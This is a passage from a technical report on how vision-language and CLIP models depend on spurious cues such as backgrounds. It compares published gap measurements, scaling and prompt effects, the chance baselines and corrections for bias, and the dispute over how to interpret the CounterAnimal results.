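Hosseini and colleagues run the search separately for recognition and false reports, then average the gaps over objects. For false reports on COCO, they use pictures that lack the object but show related things, such as other kitchen items. They exclude keyboards, dining tables and sports balls, which COCO's annotators often left unmarked.

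Here are the COCO results for five models:

| Model | Recognition with cue | Recognition without cue | False reports with cue | False reports without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 (11B) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (7B) | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

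Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, is the newest of the five models. All five are small or old compared with the leading models at the end of 2026, so their results may not hold for the leading models.

The recognition gap ranges from 10.5 points for Qwen3.5 to 20.4 for GPT-4o-mini. On false reports, GPT-4o-mini has the second-smallest gap, at 9.8 points, and LLaVA has the largest, at 19.2. One likely reason GPT-4o-mini ranks so differently on the two measures is that it answers "yes" less readily. This helps when the object is absent but causes more misses when it is present, so neither gap alone is enough to describe the model.

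How models compare also depends on whether the change is measured as a difference or a ratio. False reports from Qwen3.5 rise by 6.5 points, the smallest increase in the table, but become about 23 times as common. LLaVA's rise by 19 points and become eight times as common. Ratios are very sensitive when the starting rate is close to zero. If Qwen3.5's rate without the cue were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, its ratio would halve, but the difference would hardly change.

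The newest model, Qwen3.5, does not do best everywhere. On 100 ImageNet classes, its recognition falls from 97.0% to 83.3% when the cue is absent, while Qwen2-VL's falls from 98.4% to 91.7%. When the cue is present, Qwen3.5's false reports rise from 1.9% to 18.8%, the highest rate among the five models.

The detector seems reliable enough for this comparison. For a sample of COCO pictures from the two extremes, people agreed with it 93% of the time about whether the cue was present. Hosseini and colleagues recalculated 20 recognition gaps using human labels, and the new gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the originals.

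A bigger problem is that SpurLens keeps the largest of many gaps, which favours cues whose gaps are large by chance. Even random rankings gave average recognition gaps of 8 to 11 points on COCO for the four older models, so the 10.5 points for Qwen3.5 need a comparison with chance before they can count as evidence of dependence. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against using their results to compare models directly, because the search can select a different cue for each model and they designed it to find strong cues, not necessarily the strongest.

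### Does scale help?

Sarridis and colleagues address the question of scale with far more models, but measure only worst-group accuracy. They tested 194 CLIP-like models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two lists put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

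| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are generally better at ordinary classification and somewhat better on CelebA, where gender is the only spurious feature tested. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, model size barely predicts worst-group accuracy, though the amount of training data still predicts it moderately well.

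Larger models often have more or better training data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size, using 26 pairs within 11 sets of such models. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 pairs, with an average gain of 2.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average, but it was higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13.

In the published figures, the whole decline comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, so it doesn't show that scaling generally makes models less robust. On average, the larger model scored 14.9 points lower in those families' nine pairs and 1.5 points higher in the other 17. Results also vary widely within a family. In one set of SigLIP2 models, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for the smallest, 34.4% for the middle one and 50.4% for the largest.

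Sarridis and colleagues conclude that training data quality matters more than model size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the 25-point difference to filtering, but the two groups of models also differ in architecture.

The same study found less encouraging results for another pair of datasets, the unfiltered CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of the same scale. Models trained on DataComp-1B averaged much higher accuracy on ImageNet (77.3% against 54.0%), but both sets of models averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. The architectures differ in this comparison too. Data quality therefore looks more promising than size, but the benefit depends on how the data is filtered, and higher ImageNet accuracy doesn't guarantee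 it.

Worst-group accuracy alone can't show that larger models depend more on context, since they might just label too many cars "urban". Sarridis and colleagues provide more direct evidence by dividing UrbanCars into subgroups. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy when the background and the second object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both mismatched it. The amount of training data had correlations of 0.53 and 0.54 in the same two cases. This suggests that larger models gain accuracy more reliably when context helps, while more data is associated with better accuracy in both cases. Correlations don't measure how large these differences are, so that would require the accuracy gaps for each model.

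### The same model with different prompts

Because a zero-shot classifier compares images with sentences, changing the sentences can change the gap even though the model and pictures stay the same.

Ye and colleagues tested this with 80 standard sentence templates. They averaged all 80, picked one at random, or used SAGE, their own method, which chooses a template separately for each picture. SAGE picks the template that produces the largest difference between the highest and lowest class similarities. On Waterbirds, two versions of CLIP gave these results:

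| Templates | ViT-B/32: average | ViT-B/32: worst group | ResNet-50: average | ResNet-50: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 92.7% | 23.5% | 92.7% | 48.4% |
| One at random | 91.4% | 34.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Chosen by SAGE | 92.3% | 46.0% | 91.5% | 41.3% |

For ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy nearly doubles between the first row and the last, while average accuracy hardly changes. Which model has the larger average-minus-worst gap also changes. With all 80 templates, the gap is 69 points for ViT-B/32 and 44 for ResNet-50, but with SAGE it is 46 for ViT-B/32 and 50 for ResNet-50. A fair comparison therefore needs the same templates for both models, and preferably several sets of them.

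Figures for ViT-B/32 also vary between papers, as they do for ResNet-50. For ordinary zero-shot classification on Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 27.5% in their main results, 53 points below the average. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 41.4%, which is 27 points below the average.

Class names can matter as much as the template around them. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that changing the template had little effect on their method for correcting CLIP's scores, but more specific object names consistently improved worst-group accuracy. A more specific definition doesn't necessarily remove the background's effect, though. In the Waterbirds test of Qwen2-VL and Llama-3.2, the question defined "waterbird" with a list of species such as albatross, gull and mallard, but both models still made many more errors on landbirds pictured over water than on those pictured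 over land.

The choice of prompts also affected the results on scale. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their tests with the 80 ImageNet templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The correlation for training data rose from 0.41 to 0.49 and remained the stronger of the two.

Multimodal language models accept instructions, so one could simply tell them to ignore misleading cues. Hosseini and colleagues tried this and several other prompts on sets of ImageNet pictures. The gaps below follow from the rates they report:

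| Prompt | LLaVA: recognition gap | LLaVA: false-report gap | Qwen2-VL: recognition gap | Qwen2-VL: false-report gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 6.2 points | 10.4 points | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Majority vote over three wordings | 6.0 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| General warning about misleading backgrounds | 8.0 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Warning that names the strongest cue | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 4.0 |
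| Describe the picture first, then answer | 17.3 | 4.8 | 12.9 | 3.6 |

The general warning, which also asked the models to describe all the objects, nearly doubled the false-report gap for both models. Asking for a description of the most prominent objects first reduced that gap by more than half but at least doubled the recognition gap. With this prompt, LLaVA said "yes" less often overall, and the drop was largest for objects without their usual cue. The prompt's effect therefore can't be judged from false reports or recognition alone.

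No prompt removed either gap, which suggests that part of the problem lies in how the models represent images. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder, without the language model. The average recognition gap over 15 ImageNet classes was 8.2 points, similar to the full model's gap of about 6. But the correlation between the encoder's class gaps and the full model's was only 0.25, so the encoder's gaps poorly predict which objects the full model will miss.

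## How large a gap can chance alone produce?

Even if flowers made no difference to a model, its accuracy on beetles with flowers would rarely equal its accuracy on beetles without them, because a few more hard pictures would end up in one group by chance. The chance level is the gap to expect from such accidents alone. It is easy to calculate for a single feature in a single class. It becomes much higher when a measure adds up absolute gaps over many classes or a search keeps only the largest gap.

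### One feature in one class

Suppose the model labels a share p of a class correctly, whether or not the feature is present. Each image is then like the toss of a biased coin. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average of n tosses is p(1 − p)/n. When one average is subtracted from another, independent variances add up, so

standard deviation of the gap = √[p(1 − p) × (1/n_in + 1/n_out)]

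Gaps produced by chance average zero and are negative about as often as positive. If they follow a bell curve, about 95% lie within two standard deviations of zero, and their absolute value averages about 0.8 standard deviations (√(2/π)).

In the earlier example, a model correctly labelled 30 of 40 beetles with flowers and 54 of 60 without, a gap of −15 points. Its overall accuracy was 84%, so if flowers were irrelevant, the gap would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points and an average absolute size of 6 points. The observed gap is twice the standard deviation, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twenty. This is reasonable evidence that accuracy is lower with flowers if someone suspected them beforehand, but not if flowers had the largest gap in a search of fifty features.

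The size of the smaller group largely determines how precisely the gap can be measured. If only four of the 100 beetles had flowers, the standard deviation of the gap would be 18.7 points, and adding 1,000 beetles without flowers would lower it only to 18.4. At the same accuracy, a 10-point gap reaches two standard deviations with about 110 images in each group, while a 25-point gap does so with only 17 or 18.

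### Absolute gaps don't cancel out

RaVL's total weighted gap adds up absolute values, so a chance gap of +10 points in one class and −10 in another adds to the total twice. Lum and colleagues prove that this kind of measure is too high on average, using Jensen's inequality. For any random quantity X,

average of |X| ≥ |average of X|

and the left side is strictly larger if X can fall on both sides of zero. Let X be the measured gap in one class. Over repeated samples its average is the true gap, so the right side is the true absolute gap and the left side is what one measures on average. Every class's absolute gap is therefore too large on average, or at best correct, and the same holds for their sum. Lum and colleagues apply the argument to the average distance between each group's accuracy and the mean of all groups, but it works the same way for accuracy gaps.

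The bias in the measured absolute gap is largest when the true gap is zero, where the measured gap averages 0.8 standard deviations. When the true gap is one standard deviation, the measured gap is 17% too large on average, and at two standard deviations it is less than 1% too large. In a search over hundreds of classes, a feature will be irrelevant to most of them, and most of the bias comes from those classes.

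In a simulation, Lum and colleagues also divided about 5,000 people evenly into between five and 150 groups and calculated six common measures of how much a model's accuracy varies across groups. All six were too high, and more so when there were more groups with fewer people in each. A model could therefore seem to treat speakers of different languages less equally than people of different ages only because there are more languages than age bands. RaVL's total is even more sensitive to the number of groups because it is a sum. Dividing a test set of fixed size into twice as many classes makes the total expected by chance about 2.8 times as high.

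### Why the usual intervals fail

The bootstrap is a common way to express uncertainty. One draws images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recalculates the measure. After many repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval.

Bootstrap intervals for measures of this kind can miss the true value every time. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues created 100 groups of 50 people and a model that was exactly 80% accurate for each group, so the true variance between groups was zero. None of the 1,000 bootstrap intervals contained zero. By chance alone, the groups' accuracies in such a sample have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Bootstrap resampling preserves these chance differences and adds more sampling noise, which raises the standard deviation to about 8 points.

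Lum and colleagues correct this for the variance, where the bias has a simple form:

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups

Subtracting an estimate of the last term corrects the original result. In a bootstrap sample the sampling variance is almost twice as large, so the amount subtracted must be almost twice as large too. With this "double correction", 99.7% of the intervals contained the true value. When the groups' true accuracies ranged from 10% to 90%, 94.9% of the double-corrected intervals contained the true value, compared with 15.4% of the ordinary ones.

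The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, then compared how often it recognised high earners in different racial and age groups. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences, but the corrected ones included zero.

A squared accuracy gap can be corrected in the same way, because on average it exceeds the true squared gap by the variance of the measured gap. There is no equally simple correction for RaVL's absolute gaps. The signed gap for one feature in one class needs no correction if both were chosen beforehand.

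### RaVL's totals on scene photographs

A total above zero is not by itself evidence of a real effect, because the total is zero only if the gap is exactly zero in every class, which almost never happens. Varma and colleagues do not publish a chance level, so the estimates below are this report's own, calculated from the size of their test sets.

For the SUN397 scenes (397 classes with 50 test images each), assume that a model labels 60% of every class correctly with or without the feature, and that the feature occurs in the same number of images in every class. For five images out of 50, the standard deviation of the gap is 23 points and the average absolute gap 18.4. Multiplying by the size weight of 0.2 gives 0.037 per class, or 14.6 for all 397. The bell curve is too rough for one or two images, so the first two rows of this table come from the probabilities of each possible result:

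| Images with the feature, out of 50 | Size weight | Average chance contribution per class | Total over 397 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.019 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.023 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.055 | 21.9 |

Varma and colleagues report totals for the top-ranked features that average 9.9 and range from 5.1 to 14.0. A feature with no effect could produce any of these totals if it occurred in only a few images of most classes.

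That doesn't mean that chance did produce them, because the paper does not say how many classes each cluster occurs in. One image can add at most 0.04, so a total of 9.9 requires at least 248 images with the feature. Chance would account for about 4.8 of that total if each of the 248 images were in a different class, but only 1.1 if there were about 25 in each of ten classes. The 14.6 in the table also depends on the assumption about accuracy. It would drop to about 11.3 if half of the classes had an accuracy of 90% and the other half 30%, although the average would still be 60%.

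Knowing how many images in each class have the feature would nearly settle the question. The chance total varies little from sample to sample because it is a sum over hundreds of classes. With five images per class, its standard deviation is about 0.6, so a measured total of 17 would be clear evidence that the feature is related to accuracy, but a total of 14 would not be evidence of this.

The gaps reported for single scene classes are also less certain than they look. With 50 images in a class, the gap can be measured most precisely when 25 images have the feature and 25 don't. At 60% accuracy, the standard deviation of the gap is then 13.9 points. The 48.2-point gap for fast food restaurants with signs would be 3.5 standard deviations from zero with this equal split, but only 2.1 if five of the images had signs. The gaps for pubs, patios and chicken coops would be only 1.3 to 1.8 standard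 deviations from zero even with an equal split. These examples also come from a search across 794 clusters and 397 classes, or more than 300,000 possible combinations.

### RaVL's totals on chest X-rays

The same calculation for the X-rays assumes that the 489 images divide into roughly 110 enlarged hearts and 380 others, that the feature is equally common in both classes, and that accuracy within each class is the same with and without the feature. It uses the class accuracies that Varma and colleagues report, which are 14.0% and 91.9% for PubMedCLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder, and 80.4% and 28.0% with a ViT-B/32 encoder.

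| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance total, feature in 10% of X-rays | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| Chance total, feature in 25% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Chance total, feature in 50% | 0.075 | 0.097 |
| Total reported for the top-ranked feature | 0.041 | 0.119 |

Radiologists had marked 974 objects on these X-rays. If RaVL used these objects as its regions, clusters contained an average of about 41 regions for the ResNet-50 model (24 clusters) and 49 for the ViT-B/32 model (20 clusters), so a typical cluster would appear on at most 10% of the images. At that frequency, an irrelevant cluster would reach 0.041 about 14% of the time. Chance alone would therefore bring three or four of 24 such clusters to 0.041 on average, so the ResNet-50 total is not evidence of dependence.

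The ViT-B/32 total of 0.119 is more convincing. If the cluster appears on 10% of the X-rays, the probability of reaching that total by chance is far below 1%. At 25%, the probability is about 4%, and at 50%, 0.119 would be an ordinary result. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many X-rays contain the cluster, which the paper does not report.

### The largest of many gaps

Searching many features for the one with the largest gap adds another source of bias, because irrelevant features can show large gaps by chance. The largest of 16 independent chance gaps averages 1.8 standard deviations, the largest of 32 about 2.1, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. Averaging the largest gaps over many classes does not remove this bias, because the largest gap in each class is almost always positive.

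Hosseini and colleagues measured the effect for SpurLens, which keeps the cue with the largest gap for each object. They ranked the images at random instead of by a cue, compared the model's answers on the top and bottom of the ranking, and kept the largest gap from 16 such rankings. They repeated this 16 times for each object and averaged the results. HardImageNet, one of the datasets, consists of 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. These are the recognition gaps in percentage points:

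| Model | HardImageNet: SpurLens | HardImageNet: random | COCO: SpurLens | COCO: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

Random rankings produce a gap more than half as large as Qwen2-VL's on COCO and nearly as large as its gap on HardImageNet. In five of the 15 HardImageNet classes, Qwen2-VL's largest gap was 2.0 points, which is the effect of one image in a group of 50.

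The formula for the chance level roughly matches the 8.7-point gap from the random rankings. Qwen2-VL recognised about 88% of the COCO objects in these comparisons, and each group had 100 pictures, so the standard deviation of each gap is 4.6 points and the largest of 16 gaps should average 8.2. Hosseini and colleagues list no random result for the newer Qwen3.5, but the same formula gives a chance level of about 7 points. The model's reported gap of 10.5 points on COCO is therefore probably larger than chance alone would produce, though not by much.

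Sixteen random rankings may be the wrong number for the comparison. If all 32 cues that GPT-4 proposed for each object had passed the filter and their gaps had been independent, the random baseline would rise by about 17%. For Qwen2-VL, it would reach 6.2 points on HardImageNet, above SpurLens's 5.9, and 10.2 on COCO, still well below SpurLens's 15.2. If the filter left fewer than 16 cues, the published baseline is too strict. Cues also overlap, since a picture with a goalie stick is likely to show an ice rink too, and overlapping cues provide fewer independent chances for a large gap to appear.

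This baseline doesn't apply to a ranking chosen in advance. HardImageNet comes with its own ranking of images by spurious cues, made without looking at these models' answers. On that ranking, Qwen2-VL's average gap was 5.8 points, almost the same as the 5.9 points from SpurLens. But this ranking involved no search for the largest gap, so the average gap expected by chance is zero. With 15 classes and 50 pictures in each group, the standard deviation of the average is about 1 point. The 5.8-point gap is therefore strong evidence of a real difference, unlike the SpurLens gap.

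Selection may also help explain why the gaps in the SpurLens results shrink as the groups grow, levelling off at about 60 pictures. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the decline to small groups containing only the most extreme images. But the largest chance gap also shrinks, by about 30% when the groups double in size, so some of the decline may be noise averaging out.

### A large gap in a small group

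A large enough gap can be convincing evidence even when the groups are small. On ImageNet's validation images, which Yang and colleagues had not used in their search, CLIP recognised 30.8% of the pacifiers shown without a baby. The gap was 69.2 points, so CLIP must have recognised all the pacifiers shown with a baby.

Yang and colleagues don't give the size of either group, but the class has only 50 validation images. An accuracy of 30.8% could mean 4 correct out of 13, 8 out of 26 or 12 out of 39. Eight out of 26 seems most likely, because two other accuracies they report for this experiment, 96.2% and 91.7%, fit 25 out of 26 and 22 out of 24, and groups of 26 and 24 add up to 50.

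With 4 out of 13 correct, the 95% interval for accuracy without a baby runs from 9% to 61%, and with 8 out of 26, from 14% to 52%. The size of the gap is therefore quite uncertain, but there is little doubt that a gap exists. If the errors had nothing to do with babies, the chance that all of them would fall among the pictures without one would be about one in 3.5 million with a group of 13, one in 12 million with a group of 26, and one in 28,000 with a group of 39. These odds don't need to be adjusted for the number of features tried, because the search used other images.

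### Testing a gap by shuffling

The calculation for the pacifiers is a simple case of a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) describes how to use such tests to compare a model's performance on two groups. The test pools the images from both groups, reassigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one shows how easily chance could produce it.

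If metal clips were the top-ranked feature in RaVL's X-rays, the published total implies that the smaller group of enlarged hearts had at most about 15 X-rays. Suppose 15 of the 110 X-rays of enlarged hearts showed clips, and the model recognised 4 of these and 11 of the other 95. The gap in accuracy would be 15 points, about the same as the published gap. Randomly reassigning the clip labels among the 110 X-rays would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, 22% of the time.

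For a total over several classes, the shuffling must be done within each class. For classifiers with two labels, DiCiccio and colleagues recommend shuffling the positive and negative examples separately, so that the two groups don't need to contain the same mix of classes. On Waterbirds, shuffling backgrounds across all the birds would bring back the problem with pooled gaps.

A search for spurious features could use shuffling as follows:

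1. Count the images with and without each feature in every class, and set a minimum group size before looking at the model's accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues suggest checking beforehand that a dataset has enough images with and without each of several cues, since running the model is the most expensive step.
2. Within each class, shuffle the model's right and wrong answers among the images and recalculate the total for every feature. This has the same effect as shuffling the features, but keeps any overlap between them. Repeat it at least 1,000 times.
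3. Subtract each feature's average shuffled total from its real total and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled totals. Otherwise common features will rank highest simply because their chance level is higher.
4. Calculate the same score for every feature in every shuffle and record the highest one each time. A feature passes if its real score is above 95% of these maximum scores.
5. Measure the gaps of the features that pass on new images, using the same groups and classes.
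6. Report the number of images and correct answers in each group, with an interval for each gap.

The shuffles take little compute because the model doesn't have to label any image again. Comparing each score with the maximum over all features accounts for the number of features tested. Testing each feature separately and dividing the 5% threshold by the number of features would also do this, but with 794 clusters it would take nearly 16,000 shuffles before any feature could pass.

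New images can also avoid the bias from absolute values. One can record in the first set whether the feature raises or lowers accuracy in each class, then add up the weighted gaps in the second set with those directions fixed. A class counts positively if its new gap has the same direction as before and negatively if it doesn't. For an irrelevant feature, this total averages zero. This method requires enough images for two sets, which SUN397 doesn't have for a feature that occurs once or twice in a class.

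The plain test works for accuracy because each answer is either right or wrong, so two groups with the same accuracy have the same spread. DiCiccio and colleagues show that it can fail for other measures, such as a model's average confidence. Suppose 100 images with a feature and 1,000 without it have the same average confidence, but individual scores vary three times as much in the smaller group. Shuffling mixes the two groups and so underestimates how much the smaller group's average varies. By their formula, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one about 37% of the time. They correct this by dividing the difference between the groups by its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle.

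Shuffling also assumes that the images are independent. Twenty photographs of one butterfly on one flower are closer to one observation than to twenty, because a model that gets one wrong will probably get most of them wrong. It is better to shuffle such a set as a unit, which usually makes the gap expected by chance considerably larger.

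## Does a gap show that the model relies on the feature?

A gap too large to be chance may still be caused by something other than the feature. A model relies on flowers if adding or removing a flower, with the rest of the picture unchanged, would change its scores. An accuracy gap comes from comparing different pictures, and butterflies on flowers may also be larger, sharper or better lit than other butterflies. So neither a gap nor its absence shows whether the model relies on the feature.

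### How other differences produce a gap

Suppose a model recognises 90% of butterflies in close-ups and 50% of those in distant shots, and flowers make no difference to it. Photographers can get nearer to a butterfly that is feeding, so the pictures with flowers include more close-ups:

| | Close-ups | Distant shots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With flower | 80 | 20 | 82% |
| Without flower | 30 | 70 | 62% |

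The gap is 20 points, more than three times its standard deviation. A shuffling test would correctly show that accuracy differs between the groups, but it couldn't show whether distance or flowers caused the difference.

If someone has recorded the distance, the problem is easy to correct. Among close-ups alone the gap is zero, and the same is true of distant shots. One can also weight both groups to a common mix:

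adjusted accuracy of a group = sum over distances of (share of that distance in the common mix × the group's accuracy at that distance)

With equal shares of close-ups and distant shots, both groups score 70%.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend this kind of weighting for medical models, whose accuracy researchers often compare across racial or ethnic groups. They show that even the best possible model will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others, because the groups differ in ways that affect how hard prediction is. They distinguish "label shift", where groups differ only in how common each class is, from "presentation shift", where members of the same class look different from group to group. Comparing images within a class, as RaVL does, accounts for label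 shift but not for presentation shift, as in the butterfly close-ups.

Weighting can only correct for recorded differences. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that it may fail if data collection favoured some cases over others, unless one can specify how.

Checking a second class helps, as it does with detector errors. If photos of beetles on flowers are also mostly close-ups, camera distance will produce a positive gap for both insects.

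### How reliance can stay hidden

Because a flower changes the label only in close calls, the gap depends on how hard the pictures are to classify. If "butterfly" has a lead of 0.06 in every butterfly picture without a flower, and a flower adds 0.04 to that lead, the model labels all the pictures correctly and the gap is zero. Blur that lowers every lead by 0.07 would raise the gap to 100 points, although a flower would still add 0.04.

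Opposite effects can also cancel out. If petals hide part of the wings, they may cause as many errors as the flower's association with butterflies prevents. And if every butterfly picture shows a flower, the gap can't be measured because there are no butterfly pictures without flowers to compare.

One can look for hidden reliance in the scores instead of the labels. Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, cut the birds out of Waterbirds pictures and calculated how strongly the remaining background favoured one label:

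lead of the background = sim − sim

They calculated the same lead for the whole picture and found that the two tended to rise together. This comparison could reveal an influence too weak to change any label, but it has two weaknesses. Cutting out a bird leaves a hole in the shape of the bird. And if water backgrounds accompany waterbirds in the sample, as they do in the training set, the two leads would rise together even if the bird alone determined the whole picture's score.

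A small gap for one feature is also weak evidence about the gaps for other features. In the 2025 paper *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, researchers added two artificial marks to real images and treated only one as known. Grouping the images by the known mark did not show the much larger gaps that the other mark caused.

### CounterAnimal

The main dispute over what a gap means concerns CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built to measure how far CLIP models rely on backgrounds. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of plants and animals, removed unclear ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one version of CLIP and kept the classes in which its accuracy differed by more than five points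 between backgrounds. For each of these 45 classes, the background with the highest accuracy supplied the "easy" photographs and the one with the lowest supplied the "hard" ones. Here are five of the classes:

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% | 45.9 points |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% | 39.9 points |
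| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% | 26.7 points |
| Black swan | water | 93.6% | earth | 68.9% | 24.8 points |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% | 24.3 points |

Across all classes, the gap was 30.2 points for the model used to choose the photographs. Selection probably explains some of this, since choosing the best and worst backgrounds also picks up chance differences. But the other 20 CLIP models in the paper had gaps of between 9.4 and 24.2 points, so the gap isn't limited to one model.

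*SwordBench* (2026) still follows Wang and colleagues in interpreting the gap as reliance on the background. Their best argument is that models trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy between the easy and hard photographs, so the hard ones can't simply be harder for every model. But selecting photographs by CLIP's accuracy favours ones that are hard for CLIP for any reason. If CLIP is unusually bad at recognising perched vultures, the same pattern would appear even if the tree had no influence.

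The backgrounds in the table make this a real possibility. A vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is sitting. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying too, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that the flamingos' poses differ between the easy and hard sets.

### Attributing each error to the animal or the background

Agarwal and colleagues tested the background explanation by looking for the cause of each error. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. For each error, they used their method of masking groups of image patches to map the parts of the photograph that most increased its similarity to the wrong label. They compared this map with outlines of the foreground and background from GroundedSAM, a program that finds and outlines named objects. They counted an error as background-driven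 if the map mostly matched the background. These errors made up 6.23% in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set.

The percentages appear to be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because confusions between similar-looking classes, such as jaguars and cheetahs, account for 60.4% in the same breakdown, which is more than the share of photographs the model got wrong. If so, background-driven errors would affect 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. The 1.4-point difference is about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap.

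This is a serious challenge to the usual interpretation of CounterAnimal, but the method can miss errors that depend on the background. Suppose that parts of a picture contribute to its similarity with two labels as follows, and that the contributions simply add up:

| | "polar bear" | "Samoyed" (a white dog) |
|---|---|---|
| The bear | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Snow | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grass | 0.02 | 0.02 |

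When the bear is on snow, "polar bear" scores 0.25 and "Samoyed" scores 0.23. On grass, "Samoyed" scores 0.23 and "polar bear" scores 0.22. The model recognises this bear only because of the snow, so the gap comes entirely from the background. But in the picture with grass, the bear supplies 0.21 of the 0.23 for "Samoyed", so the error counts as foreground-driven. A map of the wrong label can't show that a helpful background is missing, or that a small contribution from the background decided between two close labels.

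The outlines seem accurate. On ImageNet pictures that already had outlines, GroundedSAM's foreground overlapped with the existing outlines by 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Agarwal and colleagues asked it to outline "foreground objects" as well as the named animal, because they wanted distracting objects to count as foreground. A hand under a dung beetle might therefore count as foreground, although Wang and colleagues treat it as background.

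### Removing the background

If the background causes the whole gap between easy and hard photographs, removing it should make the gap disappear. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) by cutting out the animal, placing it on plain grey and cropping the picture around it. For CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap remained without the original background, so the animals in the easy photographs are probably easier to recognise.

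Their program proposes several outlines for each picture, and they chose the one that gave the true label the highest probability. A real classifier wouldn't know the true label, but using it made little difference. When they instead chose the outline by how certain a group of models was, the gap was 8.8 points. The quality of the outlines mattered more, since a weaker outlining program left a gap of 12.7 points.

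With AlphaCLIP, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. AlphaCLIP takes the outline as an extra input that marks the region to focus on, but the background stays in the picture, so this result is weaker evidence of how much of the gap the background causes.

The 6.5 points that disappeared on grey are only a rough estimate of the background's effect, because cropping also enlarges small animals, which would narrow the gap if the animals in the hard photographs were smaller. The result still suggests that the background accounts for more than the tenth implied by counting background-driven errors, though the two papers used different versions of CLIP.

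Removing the background from Waterbirds also leaves much of the average-minus-worst gap. Wu and Cai showed CLIP only the bird. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) edited the image embeddings instead of the pictures. They divided the embeddings into 50 components, identified those that matched descriptions of the background, and rebuilt the embeddings without them.

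| Model and input | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, whole picture | 84.4% | 45.3% | 39.1 points |
| ViT-L/14, bird only | 88.9% | 56.5% | 32.4 points |
| ViT-B/32, original embedding | 84.8% | 38.1% | 46.7 points |
| ViT-B/32, background components removed | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 points |

Both changes raised worst-group accuracy, which is evidence that the background mattered. Zhao and colleagues also rebuilt the embeddings from all 50 components, which left the gap at 46.5 points, so the improvement came from removing the background components, not the rebuilding.

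The 32.4-point gap for birds without backgrounds is hard to explain by reliance on the background. More likely, the model classifies one kind of bird less accurately, and the average-minus-worst gap includes that difference. For the edited embeddings, some of the remaining gap could also come from background information in the components that Zhao and colleagues kept.

### Changing the background

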